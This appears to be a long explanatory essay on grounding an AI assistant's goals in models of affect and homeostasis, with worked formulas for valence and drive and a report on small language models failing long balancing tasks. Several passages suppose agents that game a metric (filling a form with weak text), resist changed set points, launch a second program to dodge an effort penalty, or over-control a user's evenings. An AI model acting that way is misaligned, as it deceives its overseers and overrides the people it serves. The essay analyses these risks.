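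If affect produces human evaluations, a good model of affect should help an agent predict them, but it doesn't follow that an agent without such a model must fail. An accountant can file a client's tax return without modelling the client's feelings. Elsewhere, Sennesh and Ramstead make the more cautious claim that grounding in affect may provide an inductive bias, meaning a built-in leaning towards some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. That depends on what a signal of affect would consist of, and they propose a specific one.

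### The affective-taxis model

Taxis is movement that follows a stimulus, as when a bacterium swims towards food. Sennesh and Ramstead suggest that valence first evolved to link an animal's inner condition with its movement through space. The first brains to steer this way probably belonged to early bilaterians, animals with a left and a right side. When the nervous system later folded into a tube inside the body, they propose, the same machinery also began to steer through an internal space whose dimensions are bodily quantities such as temperature or stored energy. A nap would move the operator through that space. On this account, the brain systems that neuroscientists usually associate with reward learning evolved later, and they speed up or slow down the movement.

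Let γ be the density of whatever attracts the animal at position z, where z can be a place or a bodily state. The valence signal r is the rate at which the logarithm of γ changes as the animal moves:

r = d(log γ)/dt = (gradient of log γ) · (velocity) = steepness × speed × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the animal's heading and the steepest way up. Suppose log γ rises by 0.5 per millimetre in the steepest direction and a worm crawls at 0.2 millimetres per second. The signal is 0.1 per second if the worm heads straight uphill, 0.05 if it heads 60 degrees away from that direction, zero if it crawls across the slope, and −0.1 if it heads straight downhill. An animal that turns until the signal is as large as possible and then moves forward will climb.

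Because of the logarithm, the signal depends on proportional change. If the density rises from 10 to 20 in two seconds, the signal averages log 2 divided by 2, or about 0.35 per second. A rise from 100 to 200 in two seconds gives the same 0.35, while a rise from 100 to 110 gives about 0.05, although it adds the same ten units as the rise from 10 to 20. Biologists call this fold-change detection. It lets an animal follow a scent that is faint in one place and overpowering in another, but the signal contains no information about the absolute amount.

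The landscape changes with the animal's needs. Sennesh and Ramstead give each attractant a weight, β, for how much it currently matters to the body, so food counts for less after a meal and another need can take over. Their equation sets the rate of change of log γ equal to the gradient times the velocity, which holds only while the landscape is fixed. If the operator sits motionless at her desk and grows hungrier, β changes, and so does log γ. The full derivative has an extra term for this, which their equation leaves out.

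Sennesh and Ramstead prefer this model to ordinary talk of reward partly because of its units. Experimenters who train an animal with fruit juice often treat the amount of juice as the reward, but no organism tries to take in as much juice as possible. The model also offers a way to infer the landscape from an animal's tracks. An animal that climbs with some randomness in its steps will, over a long period, spend time in each region in proportion to γ. Sennesh and Ramstead suggest using such tracks to train energy-based models, which are neural networks that assign a low energy, here −log γ, to favourable states. They acknowledge that the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning would remain.

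### Evidence from a worm

The behaviour of a mouse or a person reflects what it has learned to expect over the long run, not the slope at that moment. To study taxis separately, experimenters would have to switch off everything an animal had learned and keep it from learning more, or find an animal that never learned in this way. Sennesh and Ramstead take the second approach, using the small worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Researchers have sequenced its genome, mapped every connection in its nervous system and devised standard tests of its taxis. It can associate cues from different senses but not over time, so a modeller can explain its movements without first working out what it expects.

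Sennesh and Ramstead review evidence for some parts of the model. Sensory neurons that guide the worm's taxis perform fold-change detection, and interoceptive neurons appear to sense its internal state and set how much different attractants count. Activating dopamine neurons makes worms move very slowly, as if they were exploiting a patch of food. The serotonin findings are harder to reconcile. Activating serotonin neurons makes worms move as if leaving a patch, yet neurons in the worm's throat release serotonin when they sense food, and the worm then slows down, feeds and eventually lays eggs. Sennesh and Ramstead suggest that serotonin marks a shift from gathering resources to using them.

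The paper says that its hypothesis would gain support if interoceptive neurons were found to detect fold changes. Nobody has yet shown this directly, and direct evidence of fold-change detection in vertebrates is limited. The paper also describes a simulated environment for comparing its model with others, but reports no runs of it.

They also concede that a human version would need many more dimensions than metabolism and temperature, including associations across time, the concepts through which people interpret their bodily states in context, and theory of mind, the ability to represent what others think. They leave arousal to future work. Their argument began with the difficulty of separating belief from value in human behaviour, but they chose the worm because it has so little belief. Even if the model fits the worm well, that can't show that affect separates belief from value in an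 animal that has both.

### Other formulas for valence

Affective taxis is one of several attempts to define valence mathematically, and an agent would read the same operator differently depending on which definition it used. *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle* (Joffily and Coricelli, 2013) defines valence as the rate at which free energy falls. Free energy is an upper limit on surprise, which measures how improbable an agent's sensations are under its own model of the world. If free energy drops from 5 to 3 in one second, valence is +2, and if it rises back to 5 in the next second, valence is −2.

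Several familiar emotions then depend on whether the change in free energy is speeding up or slowing down. The agent feels hope when free energy falls faster and faster, and happiness when the fall slows. It feels fear when free energy rises faster and faster, and unhappiness when the rise slows. Relief comes when a rise turns into a fall, and disappointment when a fall turns into a rise. On this account, valence also regulates learning. Negative valence means the world has probably changed, so the agent should trust its old beliefs less and learn faster.

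Joffily and Coricelli tested this on a simulated slot machine that paid one dollar or nothing over 320 plays. The chance of a payout was 50% for the first hundred plays, alternated between 90% and 10% every twenty plays in the middle, and returned to 50% at the end. An agent without valence settled on an estimate of 50% and failed to track the changes. An agent that became less certain whenever its valence was negative did track them, much like a more complicated agent that explicitly estimated how changeable the machine was.

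The simulation shows why this definition is awkward for alignment, though it isn't evidence about human feelings. The simulated agent predicts whether it will get a dollar or nothing but doesn't prefer the dollar, so an unexpected win lowers its valence just as an unexpected loss does. Joffily and Coricelli accept this consequence in general terms when they replace desired states with expected states. They add that evolution shapes an agent's deepest expectations, so a healthy rabbit doesn't expect to visit foxes. But someone who wants to know what the operator values needs to distinguish the operator's hopes from her predictions.

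*How mood tunes prediction* (2020) applies the same idea to everyday mood. It proposes that when people say how their day is going, they give an overall sense of how things are going, based on how they expect free energy to change. The applicant's "fine" would then be a rough forecast of her week, and she could say it sincerely while short of sleep.

A later proposal, *Deeply felt affect* (2021) by Hesp, Ramstead and colleagues, shifts the focus to a person's confidence. Balduzzi (2026), in *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, summarises it as identifying valence with changes in a person's confidence in her model of her own actions. Sennesh and Ramstead describe valence in this proposal as the difference between expected and actual prediction error. Both descriptions imply that a person feels good when her plans are working better than she had come to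 expect.

Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Hyperscanning of Affect under Active Inference*, bring in the person's picture of herself:

valence = α × (error in the self-model) × (self-relevance) + β × (valence carried over)

This β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the earlier mood persists, and it is unrelated to the weights in the taxis model. Suppose a colleague calls the pilot study weak, which gives an error of −0.5, and the operator and her co-applicant both start with a carried-over valence of −0.2. Let α be 1 and β be 0.5. The operator designed the study, so its self-relevance for her is 0.9 and her valence is −0.55. For the co-applicant, who joined last month, self-relevance is 0.2 and valence is −0.2. Hinrichs and colleagues are mainly interested in interactions between two people, where each person's self-model depends partly on the other,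 and they propose looking for breaks in rapport in simultaneous recordings of both brains.

Balduzzi, writing in October 2026, ties valence to survival. The account uses a Jacobian, a table of how much each of a system's actions would change if one of its internal parameters changed slightly. The table's overall size measures how responsive the system is. At zero, the system no longer responds to anything, which roughly means death. Valence is the rate of change of the logarithm of the table's size, counting only the part that comes through internal inputs such as pain receptors, hunger signals and forecasts of the body's reserves. If the operator's responsiveness halved over an hour entirely because of her hunger signals, her valence would be about −0.69 per hour. If an anaesthetic halved it directly, her valence would be zero.

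Balduzzi built a simulated body to illustrate the difference between harm and felt harm. When the body could no longer forage, its reserve fell and, with the reserve signal intact, its valence became increasingly negative. With the signal blocked, the reserve ran down exactly as before but valence stayed at zero. Driving the signal artificially produced hunger in a body whose reserve was still full. Balduzzi calls the part of a feeling that reflects a real change in the body's reserves or tissue grounded, and the rest ungrounded. Some phantom limb pain is ungrounded, as is the relief opioids bring while an injury continues. In another simulation, a body learned to maximise its own responsiveness. Injury felt good at first, but then the reserve collapsed and the tissue was lost.

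Several of these results follow directly from the definitions, and Balduzzi says that the model is so far from biology that only its qualitative behaviour matters. Still, the simulations give a reason not to make the operator's valence the agent's target. An agent rewarded for raising her valence could do so by weakening the signals that let her notice she is tired.

The accounts disagree about ordinary events too. Suppose the funder unexpectedly emails on Thursday to extend the deadline by a week:

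| Account | What valence measures | What the email would do |
|---|---|---|
| Sennesh and Ramstead, in the form they give for the worm | Movement up the landscape of needs | Little until she sleeps and starts to recover |
| Joffily and Coricelli | How fast free energy is falling | Lower valence with the surprise, then raise it as she adjusts |
| Hesp and colleagues | Change in confidence in her own plans | Raise it if she now expects her plan to work |
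| Hinrichs and colleagues | Errors about herself, plus earlier mood | Raise it more if she sees the deadline as a test of herself |
| Balduzzi | Felt movement away from death | Raise it at once if the deadline had been a threat in her body's forecasts |

Most of these accounts also treat valence as a rate of change. If the operator has been equally exhausted since Monday, the taxis signal is zero. Joffily and Coricelli likewise count a constant state as neutral, even when surprise is high, and Balduzzi assigns a valence of about zero to any system in a steady state. An agent that read the operator's valence perfectly might therefore find nothing wrong on Wednesday, even though she still needs sleep.

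### Estimating a user's condition from outside

Except for the brain recordings that Hinrichs and colleagues suggest, these formulas mostly don't specify how an assistant would get its readings. Balduzzi proposes estimating responsiveness from the brain's reaction to magnetic pulses or from the pupils, then blocking or driving a signal to isolate the felt part. This is hardly practical for an assistant that helps with forms. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, September 2026), a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, starts from evidence that an everyday assistant might have. Ferreira coins the term allo-interoception for estimating another's internal condition from external traces such as speech, posture, typing, delays in replying and data from wearable devices. An agent would have to infer a user's fatigue in this way because it can't feel it directly, as she does.

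Like a raised pulse, the other traces have several possible causes. Ferreira notes that a slow reply may mean the user is tired, disagrees, is confused or has left the room. Combining traces helps. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that the operator is stressed, and her watch shows a raised pulse, which occurs half the time when she is stressed and a quarter of the time when she isn't. The probability of stress rises to 57%. If the watch also shows no steps, and a raised pulse without steps occurs 45% of the time when she is stressed and 5% of the time when she isn't, the probability is 86%. The agent still wouldn't know whether the cause was the grant, a family illness or the agent's own reminders.

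Ferreira therefore wants the estimates to remain uncertain and open to correction by the user, and wants the agent to learn what a trace means for a particular person. The agent would then weigh the estimate against the user's goals and permissions before deciding whether to act, ask, wait or stay silent. In one of Ferreira's examples, an assistant receives a critical warning from a system at work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that the user has not moved for hours. The three signals alone do not determine which should come first. If the messages said that a child was on the way to hospital, they would take priority over the warning.

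The right of correction is in tension with the affectivist argument. If the agent infers that the operator is exhausted and she says she is fine, Ferreira's rule lets her statement count against the estimate, although Sennesh and Ramstead turned to affect because they distrusted what operators say. Without that rule, an agent could overrule her about her own feelings based on data from a wristwatch. Ferreira also notes that an agent watching one person will capture information about colleagues and visitors who never agreed to it, and proposes strict limits on what it may perceive and infer. The paper reports no empirical results, so the accuracy of such estimates remains unknown.

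### Does affect remove the ambiguity of behaviour?

Suppose the agent knew the operator's valence at every moment, whatever its source. If her valence rises while she browses the news on Wednesday, the agent can rule out the perverse account, on which she picks what she dislikes, and any account on which browsing is worth nothing to her. Knowing her valence would therefore break the tie that Armstrong and Mindermann found between a reward function and its reverse.

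In the taxis model, the signal would also show the size of the difference. If the landscape doesn't change, adding up r over a period gives the total change in log γ. Ten minutes of news at 0.02 per minute adds 0.2 to log γ, raising γ by about 22%. Ten minutes with the budget at −0.05 per minute subtracts 0.5, lowering γ by about 39%. Getting such figures from behaviour alone would require assumptions about how she chooses.

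An agent has to infer valence, or how good or bad the operator feels, from readings such as her pulse, tone of voice or neural firing, so it needs a rule that maps those readings to valence. Suppose one account of the operator combines a reward function, a planner and such a rule, and fits everything the agent has recorded. A second account reverses all three, so that she values the opposite, picks what she values least, and feels bad whenever the first rule had her feeling good. It predicts the same behaviour and readings and is about as short, so even with the bodily data, neither fit nor simplicity favours one account over the other.

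Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar case in an appendix. Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house. Only one pair of cards in his hand could beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and trusts her cards, or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and takes his confidence as a sign that he will win. The reward functions for these two goals are exact opposites in this hand. Looking at how Alice decides could show which goal she has. If she works out her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she wants the money. If she works it out from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half, she wants to lose to him.

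This works only if the observer is confident that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is the chance of winning. A label in a computer program might be misleading, and a brain has no labels at all, so an observer of the operator's nervous system would also have to ask whether what seemed to be her valence really was.

Something other than behaviour has to fix the direction of the scale. Sennesh and Ramstead could appeal to evolution, since a signal that steered animals towards food and away from injury for hundreds of millions of years is a reasonable candidate for pleasure and displeasure. Balduzzi uses physics, assuming that movement towards death feels bad when a creature registers it, and says that a creature for which negative valence felt good would refute the hypothesis. These assumptions are much less controversial than most claims about what a particular operator wants,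 and they are the kind of built-in assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann called for. The proof still holds, and affect offers one plausible way to meet its requirement. A developer who instead set the rule by asking people how they felt would be relying on self-report again.

With the direction settled, the agent would still have to separate belief from value. Joffily and Coricelli note that the same sensation can change free energy differently depending on what the agent believes caused it. In Balduzzi's simulations, a false warning lowers valence although the body's reserve barely changes. If the operator dreads Friday because she wrongly thinks that this funder never grants extensions, even a perfect reading of her dread would reflect that mistake. The agent would need to know what she believes to decide whether to help her work faster or show her the extension policy.

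Valence also covers too short a period for her purposes. In the figures above, the news improves her state on Wednesday and the budget worsens it, so an agent that followed her current feelings would bring her more news. Sennesh and Ramstead would answer that human choices follow a predicted long-run landscape, and they claim that functions over internal states can capture even lasting preferences, such as the desire to keep a promise. But they don't build such a function for a person. It would have to include how she expects to feel when the funder's decision arrives months later, and why she might choose a miserable Thursday for the sake of that outcome.

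## Giving the agent goals with target ranges

Valence can miss exhaustion that stays constant, but an agent that compared the applicant's sleep with a target would register a deficit until she slept. It would also know when to stop, since eight hours in bed might meet the target and twelve would exceed it. Homeostasis works this way in the body, and Moerland and colleagues note that it led researchers to build learning agents that switch between goals. Using a target doesn't imply that the agent feels anything. A designer can set one for the operator's sleep, the agent's battery or the number of finished sections.

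### Homeostatic reinforcement learning

Keramati and Gutkin combined two older theories that each left something out. Models of homeostasis explained why a hungry animal eats, but not how it learns a complicated route to food. Reinforcement learning explained how it learns the route, but took the reward as given. Keramati and Gutkin define the reward as a fall in drive, where drive measures how far the body is from all its set points together. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the deviations from the set points, then

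drive = (|d₁|ⁿ + |d₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose an animal is 4 units short of energy and 1 unit short of water, with n = 4 and m = 2. Its drive is the square root of 4⁴ + 1⁴, or about 16. It then eats three identical meals, each supplying 2 units of energy:

| Event | Energy shortfall | Water shortfall | Drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 1 | 16.03 | |
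| First meal | 2 | 1 | 4.12 | 11.91 |
| Second meal | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 3.12 |
| Third meal | −2 | 1 | 4.12 | −3.12 |

The third meal takes the animal past its set point, so it counts as a punishment. The reward for a drink depends on how hungry the animal is. Correcting the water shortfall gives a reward of 0.03 at the start, 0.12 after the first meal and 1 after the second. The animal therefore deals with its larger need first and the smaller one later.

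This ordering depends on the exponents. If n and m are both 1, the drive is the sum of the deviations, and a unit of water is worth as much as a unit of energy however hungry the animal is. (Keramati and Gutkin call this case Euclidean distance, which requires both exponents to be 2.) Keramati and Gutkin choose n larger than m, and m larger than 1, which also makes the animal avoid risk. With a single variable and the exponents above, the drive is the square of the deviation. A guaranteed deviation of 2 then gives a drive of 4, while a coin toss between 0 and 4 gives an average drive of 8.

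### Reward and stability

Keramati and Gutkin prove that, if an animal discounts future rewards, the behaviour that collects the most reward is also the behaviour that keeps the body closest to its set points over time. Their proof treats time as continuous, but a version with separate steps is short. Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive after one step, and γ the discount factor. The discounted rewards add up to

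D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, so it can raise the total only by lowering the drives that come after it. The reward is zero while the applicant stays equally tired, just as her valence was. But an agent that plans ahead can still get reward by helping her recover, and it gets more the sooner she recovers.

Without discounting, the proof fails because the total reward depends only on the drive's first and last values. Suppose one plan takes the drive from 16 straight to 1, and another takes it from 16 to 100 and then to 1. The total reward is 15 for both, although the second plan might kill the animal on the way. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the total is still 15 for the first plan but falls to 5.1 for the second.

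Discounting also affects the order in which the agent acts. Keramati and Gutkin predict that an animal facing two outcomes will take the one that reduces its deviation before the one that increases it. By the same reasoning, a grant agent would prefer a restful Wednesday and a frantic Friday to the reverse. Some applicants would rather get the hard part over with, and the formula would not account for that unless someone adjusted it.

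*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) examines when an algorithm can solve a related problem, in which the agent minimises the expected size of the deviation left at the end. Distributional dynamic programming tracks the probability of each possible total, whereas ordinary methods track only the average. It can solve the problem whenever there is a fixed end date. For a task with no end, the guarantee covers only drives in which n equals m and deviations grow by a constant factor at each step. The grant application has an end date, but looking after the applicant's health does not, and the guarantee for endless tasks doesn't cover the exponents in the example above.

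### What the theory explains in animals

The best test of the theory is behaviour that seems to make an animal's condition worse. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after a distinctive cue. The drop in temperature was large on the first day and disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the researchers presented the cue without the ethanol. The animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves before the injection.

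The classical drive-reduction theory of the 1940s can't easily explain why an animal would leave its set point when nothing is wrong. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent chose between warming up and doing nothing whenever it saw the cue. It learned to warm up because this made the later deviation, and so the punishment, smaller. An assistant could similarly learn to clear an operator's Thursday morning before a planned late night. It could also clear the morning unnecessarily, if she then cancels the late night.

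The theory also reproduces some simpler findings. Rats work harder for food when they are hungrier or the portions are larger, and a shortage of calcium reduces their appetite for phosphorus. In another experiment, thirsty animals pecked a key for water. They pecked more and more when the water came by mouth, then stopped as their thirst faded. But they never developed the habit of pecking when the same amount went straight into the stomach through a tube. Keramati and Gutkin explain this by proposing that the brain estimates from taste how much a drink will relieve thirst and computes the reward from that estimate. Water that the animal can't taste would therefore produce no reward, even though it relieves thirst.

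The estimate can also be too high, which is how they explain the appeal of saccharin, a sweetener with no calories. Their proof holds only if the estimates are right on average. They also model overeating by adding a fixed bonus for tasty food. In the example above, a bonus of 4 per meal would turn the third meal's loss of 3.12 into a gain of 0.88, but the fourth would still be a clear loss, so the animal would settle above its set point. An assistant would have the same weakness if its developer added a bonus for every thumbs-up, because a flattering draft could then earn reward after the application needed no more work.

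Keramati and Gutkin chose the form of the drive partly to fit known behaviour, so these results show that one formula can account for many findings, but don't establish that brains compute it. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* later extended the theory to the appetite for salt, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* extended it to eating over long periods.

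### The case for bounded goals

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher in Estonia, argues that AI agents should have several goals with target ranges instead of one quantity to maximise. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta restate the case in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*. Organisms have to meet several needs, and neglecting any of them is dangerous. Too much of a good thing harms the need it was meant to serve, as overeating does, as well as other goals. An agent whose goals have an upper limit also has less to gain from extreme measures.

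In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of a content recommender, maximising only revenue and engagement raised each to about 7.1 and could leave nothing for diversity or well-being. If the designer instead sets a target of 5 for both revenue and engagement, the system stops there, having used half of the shared resource. The other half is enough for diversity and well-being to reach 5 as well, though nothing in the objective makes the system spend it on them. If the designer sets both targets at 8, the system can't reach them and again ends up at about 7.1 each. The protection therefore depends on setting targets that the agent can reach without using up the resource.

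Once every variable is in range, the agent can also stop working. If it were maximising the applicant's chance of funding, it could always find another sentence to polish, but with a target for each section, it can leave her alone when the sections are done. The operator can also change the agent's goals easily, in principle, by moving a set point instead of redesigning the whole reward. For example, if the funder extends the deadline by a week, the applicant only has to change one date.

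We can be less sure that the agent would accept the change. An agent that judges the future by its present set points has some reason to resist new ones, although the reason is weaker when it has little to lose. The benefits are also limited because drive can't fall below zero, but drive has no upper limit. With the exponents above, the drive for one variable is the square of its deviation, so a deviation of 10 gives a drive of 100. An agent facing a large enough deficit could therefore still find drastic action worthwhile.

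### The operator's needs as variables

The formula works equally well if the deviations belong to someone other than the agent. For the grant applicant, a designer might track the hours of sleep she has missed, the number of sections she is behind schedule, and the hours she has worked beyond an agreed daily limit. Suppose that at ten on Wednesday evening these are 3, 2 and 1, which gives a drive of 9.90. The agent considers three actions and predicts how each would leave her by morning:

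| Action | Sleep missed | Sections behind | Excess hours | Drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urge her to write another section | 4 | 1 | 2 | 16.52 | −6.62 |
| Suggest bed and leave the writing | 1 | 3 | 1 | 9.11 | 0.79 |
| Suggest bed and draft the routine sections itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.73 | 8.17 |

The agent would do the drafting. If it could only suggest that she go to bed, the application would be furthest from its target range by Thursday morning, and the agent would turn to that. It wouldn't chase her at midnight or lock her laptop for the rest of the week. But "sections behind" doesn't measure a section's quality, so an agent with these variables could fill the form with weak text and count the deficit as gone.

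Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, replaces the single set point with a preferred range, so that small variations within the range cost nothing. The penalty can also be steeper on one side than the other, which suits a deadline, since submitting a day early is harmless and submitting a day late may be fatal. Candia-Rivera is concerned with variables inside the agent, but the reward has a form that a designer could also use for an operator:

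reward = task reward − λ × (weighted penalties for leaving the ranges)

Here λ sets how much regulation counts relative to the task. Subtracting the penalty doesn't by itself prevent success at the task from making up for a severe internal breakdown, although Candia-Rivera suggests that this form does. Suppose submitting the application is worth 20, λ is 1 and the penalty is the square of the hours of sleep missed. The agent would accept four hours of lost sleep, a penalty of 16, to get the application in. If someone raised the value of submitting to 40, it would accept six hours. A firm limit on her lost sleep would need a separate rule that no reward could override.

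Learning is another difficulty when the body belongs to someone else. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that began with no knowledge of which actions were harmful, 30 units from its set point, and moved one unit at a time. Over a million trials it never strayed more than 40 units, because it usually drifted back towards familiar states and had already learned to avoid the harmful direction there. Among 100,000 such agents, each running for 1,500 trials, the largest deviation was 61. These deviations hurt no one in the simulation, but an assistant that learned this way with a real operator would have to overwork her to find out that overwork is bad for her, so it would need to know most of what harms her before it started.

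The agent also needs to measure each variable. It can easily count finished sections, but for sleep and fatigue it must rely on the same imperfect evidence as before, such as a watch or the operator's own reports. An agent with a perfect formula could still act on a bad estimate or interfere with the device that supplies it.

### Set points for abstract goals

Biology more or less fixes the target range for sleep, but not for the quality of a grant application. Homeostatic reinforcement learning offers one way to derive such goals from bodily needs. In Keramati and Gutkin's account, money doesn't itself reduce any bodily deficit, but it acquires value because an animal or person learns that it leads to things that do. A grant applicant would then want funding because she had learned, over many such steps, that it leads to a salary and then to food and shelter. This seems unlikely to explain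 all of her interest in the research.

A more direct route is to give the abstract goal its own set point. The equation requires only a quantity and a target, so it can treat a shortfall of three sections the same way as a shortfall of three units of energy. As with ordinary goals, the value of an action then depends on how much remains to be done. Finishing a section is very valuable on Thursday evening when two are still missing, but once the form is complete, an extra section has no value, or negative value if the funder sets a page limit.

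People also change such targets. If the applicant wins this grant, she may aim for a larger one next year. An agent that raised the target every time she met it would always have a limit on its goal, but that limit could keep rising throughout her career. The designer would therefore have to decide who may change the targets, as well as where they start.

Some goals have no natural upper limit. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) separates bounded goals, which it associates with biological needs, from unbounded goals, such as money, that serve as means to other ends. For unbounded goals it recommends diminishing returns, in which each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Suppose an agent divides ten hours between improving the budget and improving the summary, and the value of each is the square root of the hours spent on it. Spending all ten hours on one gives a total value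 of about 3.2, while spending five on each gives about 4.5. If each hour instead added one unit of value, every split would total 10, and the agent would have no reason to balance the two.

### Language models on long balancing tasks

Many agents now run on language models, so a designer might try to set target ranges by writing them into the instructions. Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether language models can follow such goals for long. Pihlakas and colleagues report that most of the work took place at a hackathon in early 2025. The tests used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. Each model attempted four text-based tasks ten times, with 100 steps per attempt. After every step, the model received the current figures and a reward that correctly penalised overshooting or showed diminishing returns.

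| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep one quantity near a target despite random disturbances | Both models largely succeeded |
| Keep two independent quantities near their targets | Both often drove one of them far past its target |
| Divide a limited harvest between two goals with diminishing returns | Both often gave everything to one goal, and less often after a hint to balance them |
| Harvest a food supply that regrows | One model took too little and the other too much, though without exhausting the supply |

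In one attempt at the second task, GPT-4o mini began raising the amount it added to one quantity by five at a time at step 31. By step 99 it was adding 325, and it finished about 11,000 units above the target. In one attempt at the third, Claude 3.5 Haiku split the harvest fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 on it gave all of it to the first goal. The final totals were 1,076 and 154.

The models often performed well at first, and they failed long before their context windows filled up. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model may start copying its own recent actions instead of responding to the new figures. They also wonder whether developers train models on a simple sum of several scores, which would not reward balancing them. They did not test either explanation. Pihlakas and colleagues point to a similar pattern in Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending machine.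 Every model in that test failed in some runs, with no clear link to when its context window filled up.

It is hard to tell how common the failures are, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish illustrative excerpts without failure rates or total scores. They say that some attempts went well to the end. In several excerpts the models keep the second quantity within about ten units of its target, although Pihlakas and Kuriakose write that the models neglected it. The models are two years old, so developers would have to repeat the tests on the much more capable models of 2026 before drawing conclusions about current agents.

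The tests also covered only models that read about their rewards in text, not models trained on those rewards, so the results don't show how an agent trained by homeostatic reinforcement learning would behave. For the grant agent, the results are a reason to have ordinary code do the arithmetic instead of the language model. A few lines could track the applicant's hours and block reminders after ten at night, regardless of how the model had behaved over the previous ninety steps.

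### Choosing the targets

Keramati and Gutkin treat the set points and exponents of an animal as products of evolution. An assistant has no such history, so someone has to choose its variables, targets and units. Even the units can change what the agent does. Suppose the applicant has missed two hours of sleep and is three sections behind. Raised to the fourth power, these contribute 16 and 81, so the application comes first. If the designer had counted sleep in half-hours, the same sleep deficit would be 4 and contribute 256, so sleep would come first. The choice of units determines how much sleep a section is worth, which is the kind of exchange rate that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt people have.

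A bad target can also distort how the agent treats the good ones. Suppose the designer sets a target of nine hours of sleep for a woman who is healthy on six and rarely sleeps longer. She then has a permanent deficit of 3. Catching up on two missing sections should be worth 4 to the agent, but the sleep deficit reduces that to 0.85. The agent would keep trying to get her to sleep more while the application fell further behind.

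Asking the applicant for her targets would rely on stated preferences, and inferring them from her past weeks would give a person who always works too much a target of working too much. For a few variables, such as sleep, general knowledge about people provides a reasonable starting range. This is an advantage over proposals that depend only on her words or choices, but general knowledge is much less useful for determining what she wants the research to achieve.

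Organisations may be easier to serve in this way than individuals. The university's grants office has budgets, staff hours and turnaround times, and may already have set written limits for some of them. An agent could work within those limits without measuring anyone's feelings. It would still miss whatever the limits left out, such as the quality of the advice given to applicants.

### Effort after the target is met

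A goal can have an upper limit and still justify unlimited effort, because the agent may never be certain that it has met the goal. Suppose the agent has submitted the application and is 99% sure that the funder received it. If a lost application would mean a drive of 16, the expected drive is 0.16. Checking the funder's website might raise the agent's confidence to 99.9%, which would lower the expected drive to 0.016. Phoning the funder or sending a paper copy by courier would lower it further. If everything else is in range and there is no penalty for acting, each step earns the agent a little more reward. A target range doesn't solve this by itself, since the agent can be just as unsure whether it is inside the range.

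The designer could tell the agent to treat 98% as good enough, or penalize it for effort. But an agent that can write software could avoid the penalty by starting a second program to do the checking. By the agent's own standards, this would be an improvement for little effort. To prevent it, the designer would have to make the agent treat the second program's actions as its own. The designer could also include variables that excessive checking would disturb, such as the number of times the agent has contacted the funder. This would help, but the designer would have to anticipate those variables.

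The agent is also still an ordinary maximiser. A homeostatic reward function is fixed if its inputs include both the meal and the state of the body, and the agent maximises the total reward from that function. The same meal gave a reward of 11.9 at first and −3.1 later because the agent's needs had changed, while the function stayed the same. Any protection has to come from the shape of the function, in which the reward for getting more of something shrinks and eventually becomes negative.

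That shape limits how much of each thing the agent seeks at one time, but not how much it prepares for later. An assistant that expected the applicant to be short of sleep before every deadline could block out her evenings for the next year, even while all its variables were in range. Each blocked evening would reduce a deviation it predicted, and it would have no reason to leave her evenings free unless her freedom to plan them was also one of its variables.

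## Building in drives like those of humans and other mammals

Someone has to choose the variables for an agent with target ranges, and the agent ignores any that person forgets. Mammals are born with evolved drives. Several researchers therefore propose giving artificial agents drives modelled on those of mammals, especially those that lead people to care about each other. The agent would start out wanting roughly the right kinds of thing and learn the details from people.

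### Mammalian values

Sarma and Hay begin with the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If that is right, a machine won't acquire human values just by becoming more intelligent. In their example, a household cooking robot correctly infers that the family cat is nutritious but doesn't know what the cat means to the family. A simple rule about animals wouldn't settle every case, since a farm animal may be both a companion and food.

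They propose deliberately building part of the human mind into the machine. They informally divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. The applicant's attachment to the people in her laboratory would be mammalian. She uses human cognition to work out now that she will need money for their salaries next spring, and grants and deadlines are products of history. An AI agent would combine the mammalian part with its own kind of cognition. It could learn much of the cultural part from books, films and the internet, as a child learns a culture's food customs without living through the centuries that produced them.

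For the mammalian part, Sarma and Hay turn to affective neuroscience, which links emotions to brain circuits. Jaak Panksepp, who gave the field its name, and Lucy Biven describe seven emotional systems that mammals share. The last column shows how each might appear in the applicant's week:

| System | What it does in mammals | The applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking | Drives exploration and the search for whatever the other systems need | Hunts for a better way to present her results |
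| Rage | Directs an attack at a particular threat | Fumes when a colleague claims credit for her pilot study |
| Fear | Produces a state the animal wants to leave, often by freezing and then fleeing | Puts off opening the budget |
| Lust | Leads to courtship and mating | Keeps Saturday evening free for a date |
| Care | Produces tenderness towards the young and other loved ones | Leaves at three to collect her daughter |
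| Panic/grief | Makes separation painful and so pushes animals towards company | Is upset when her co-applicant talks of leaving |
| Play | Builds bonds and skills through mock contests in which animals swap roles | Trades jokes with her co-applicant between drafts |

Most of these circuits lie beneath the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which is highly developed in humans. Panksepp held that these deeper regions differ less between species than the capacity for thought does.

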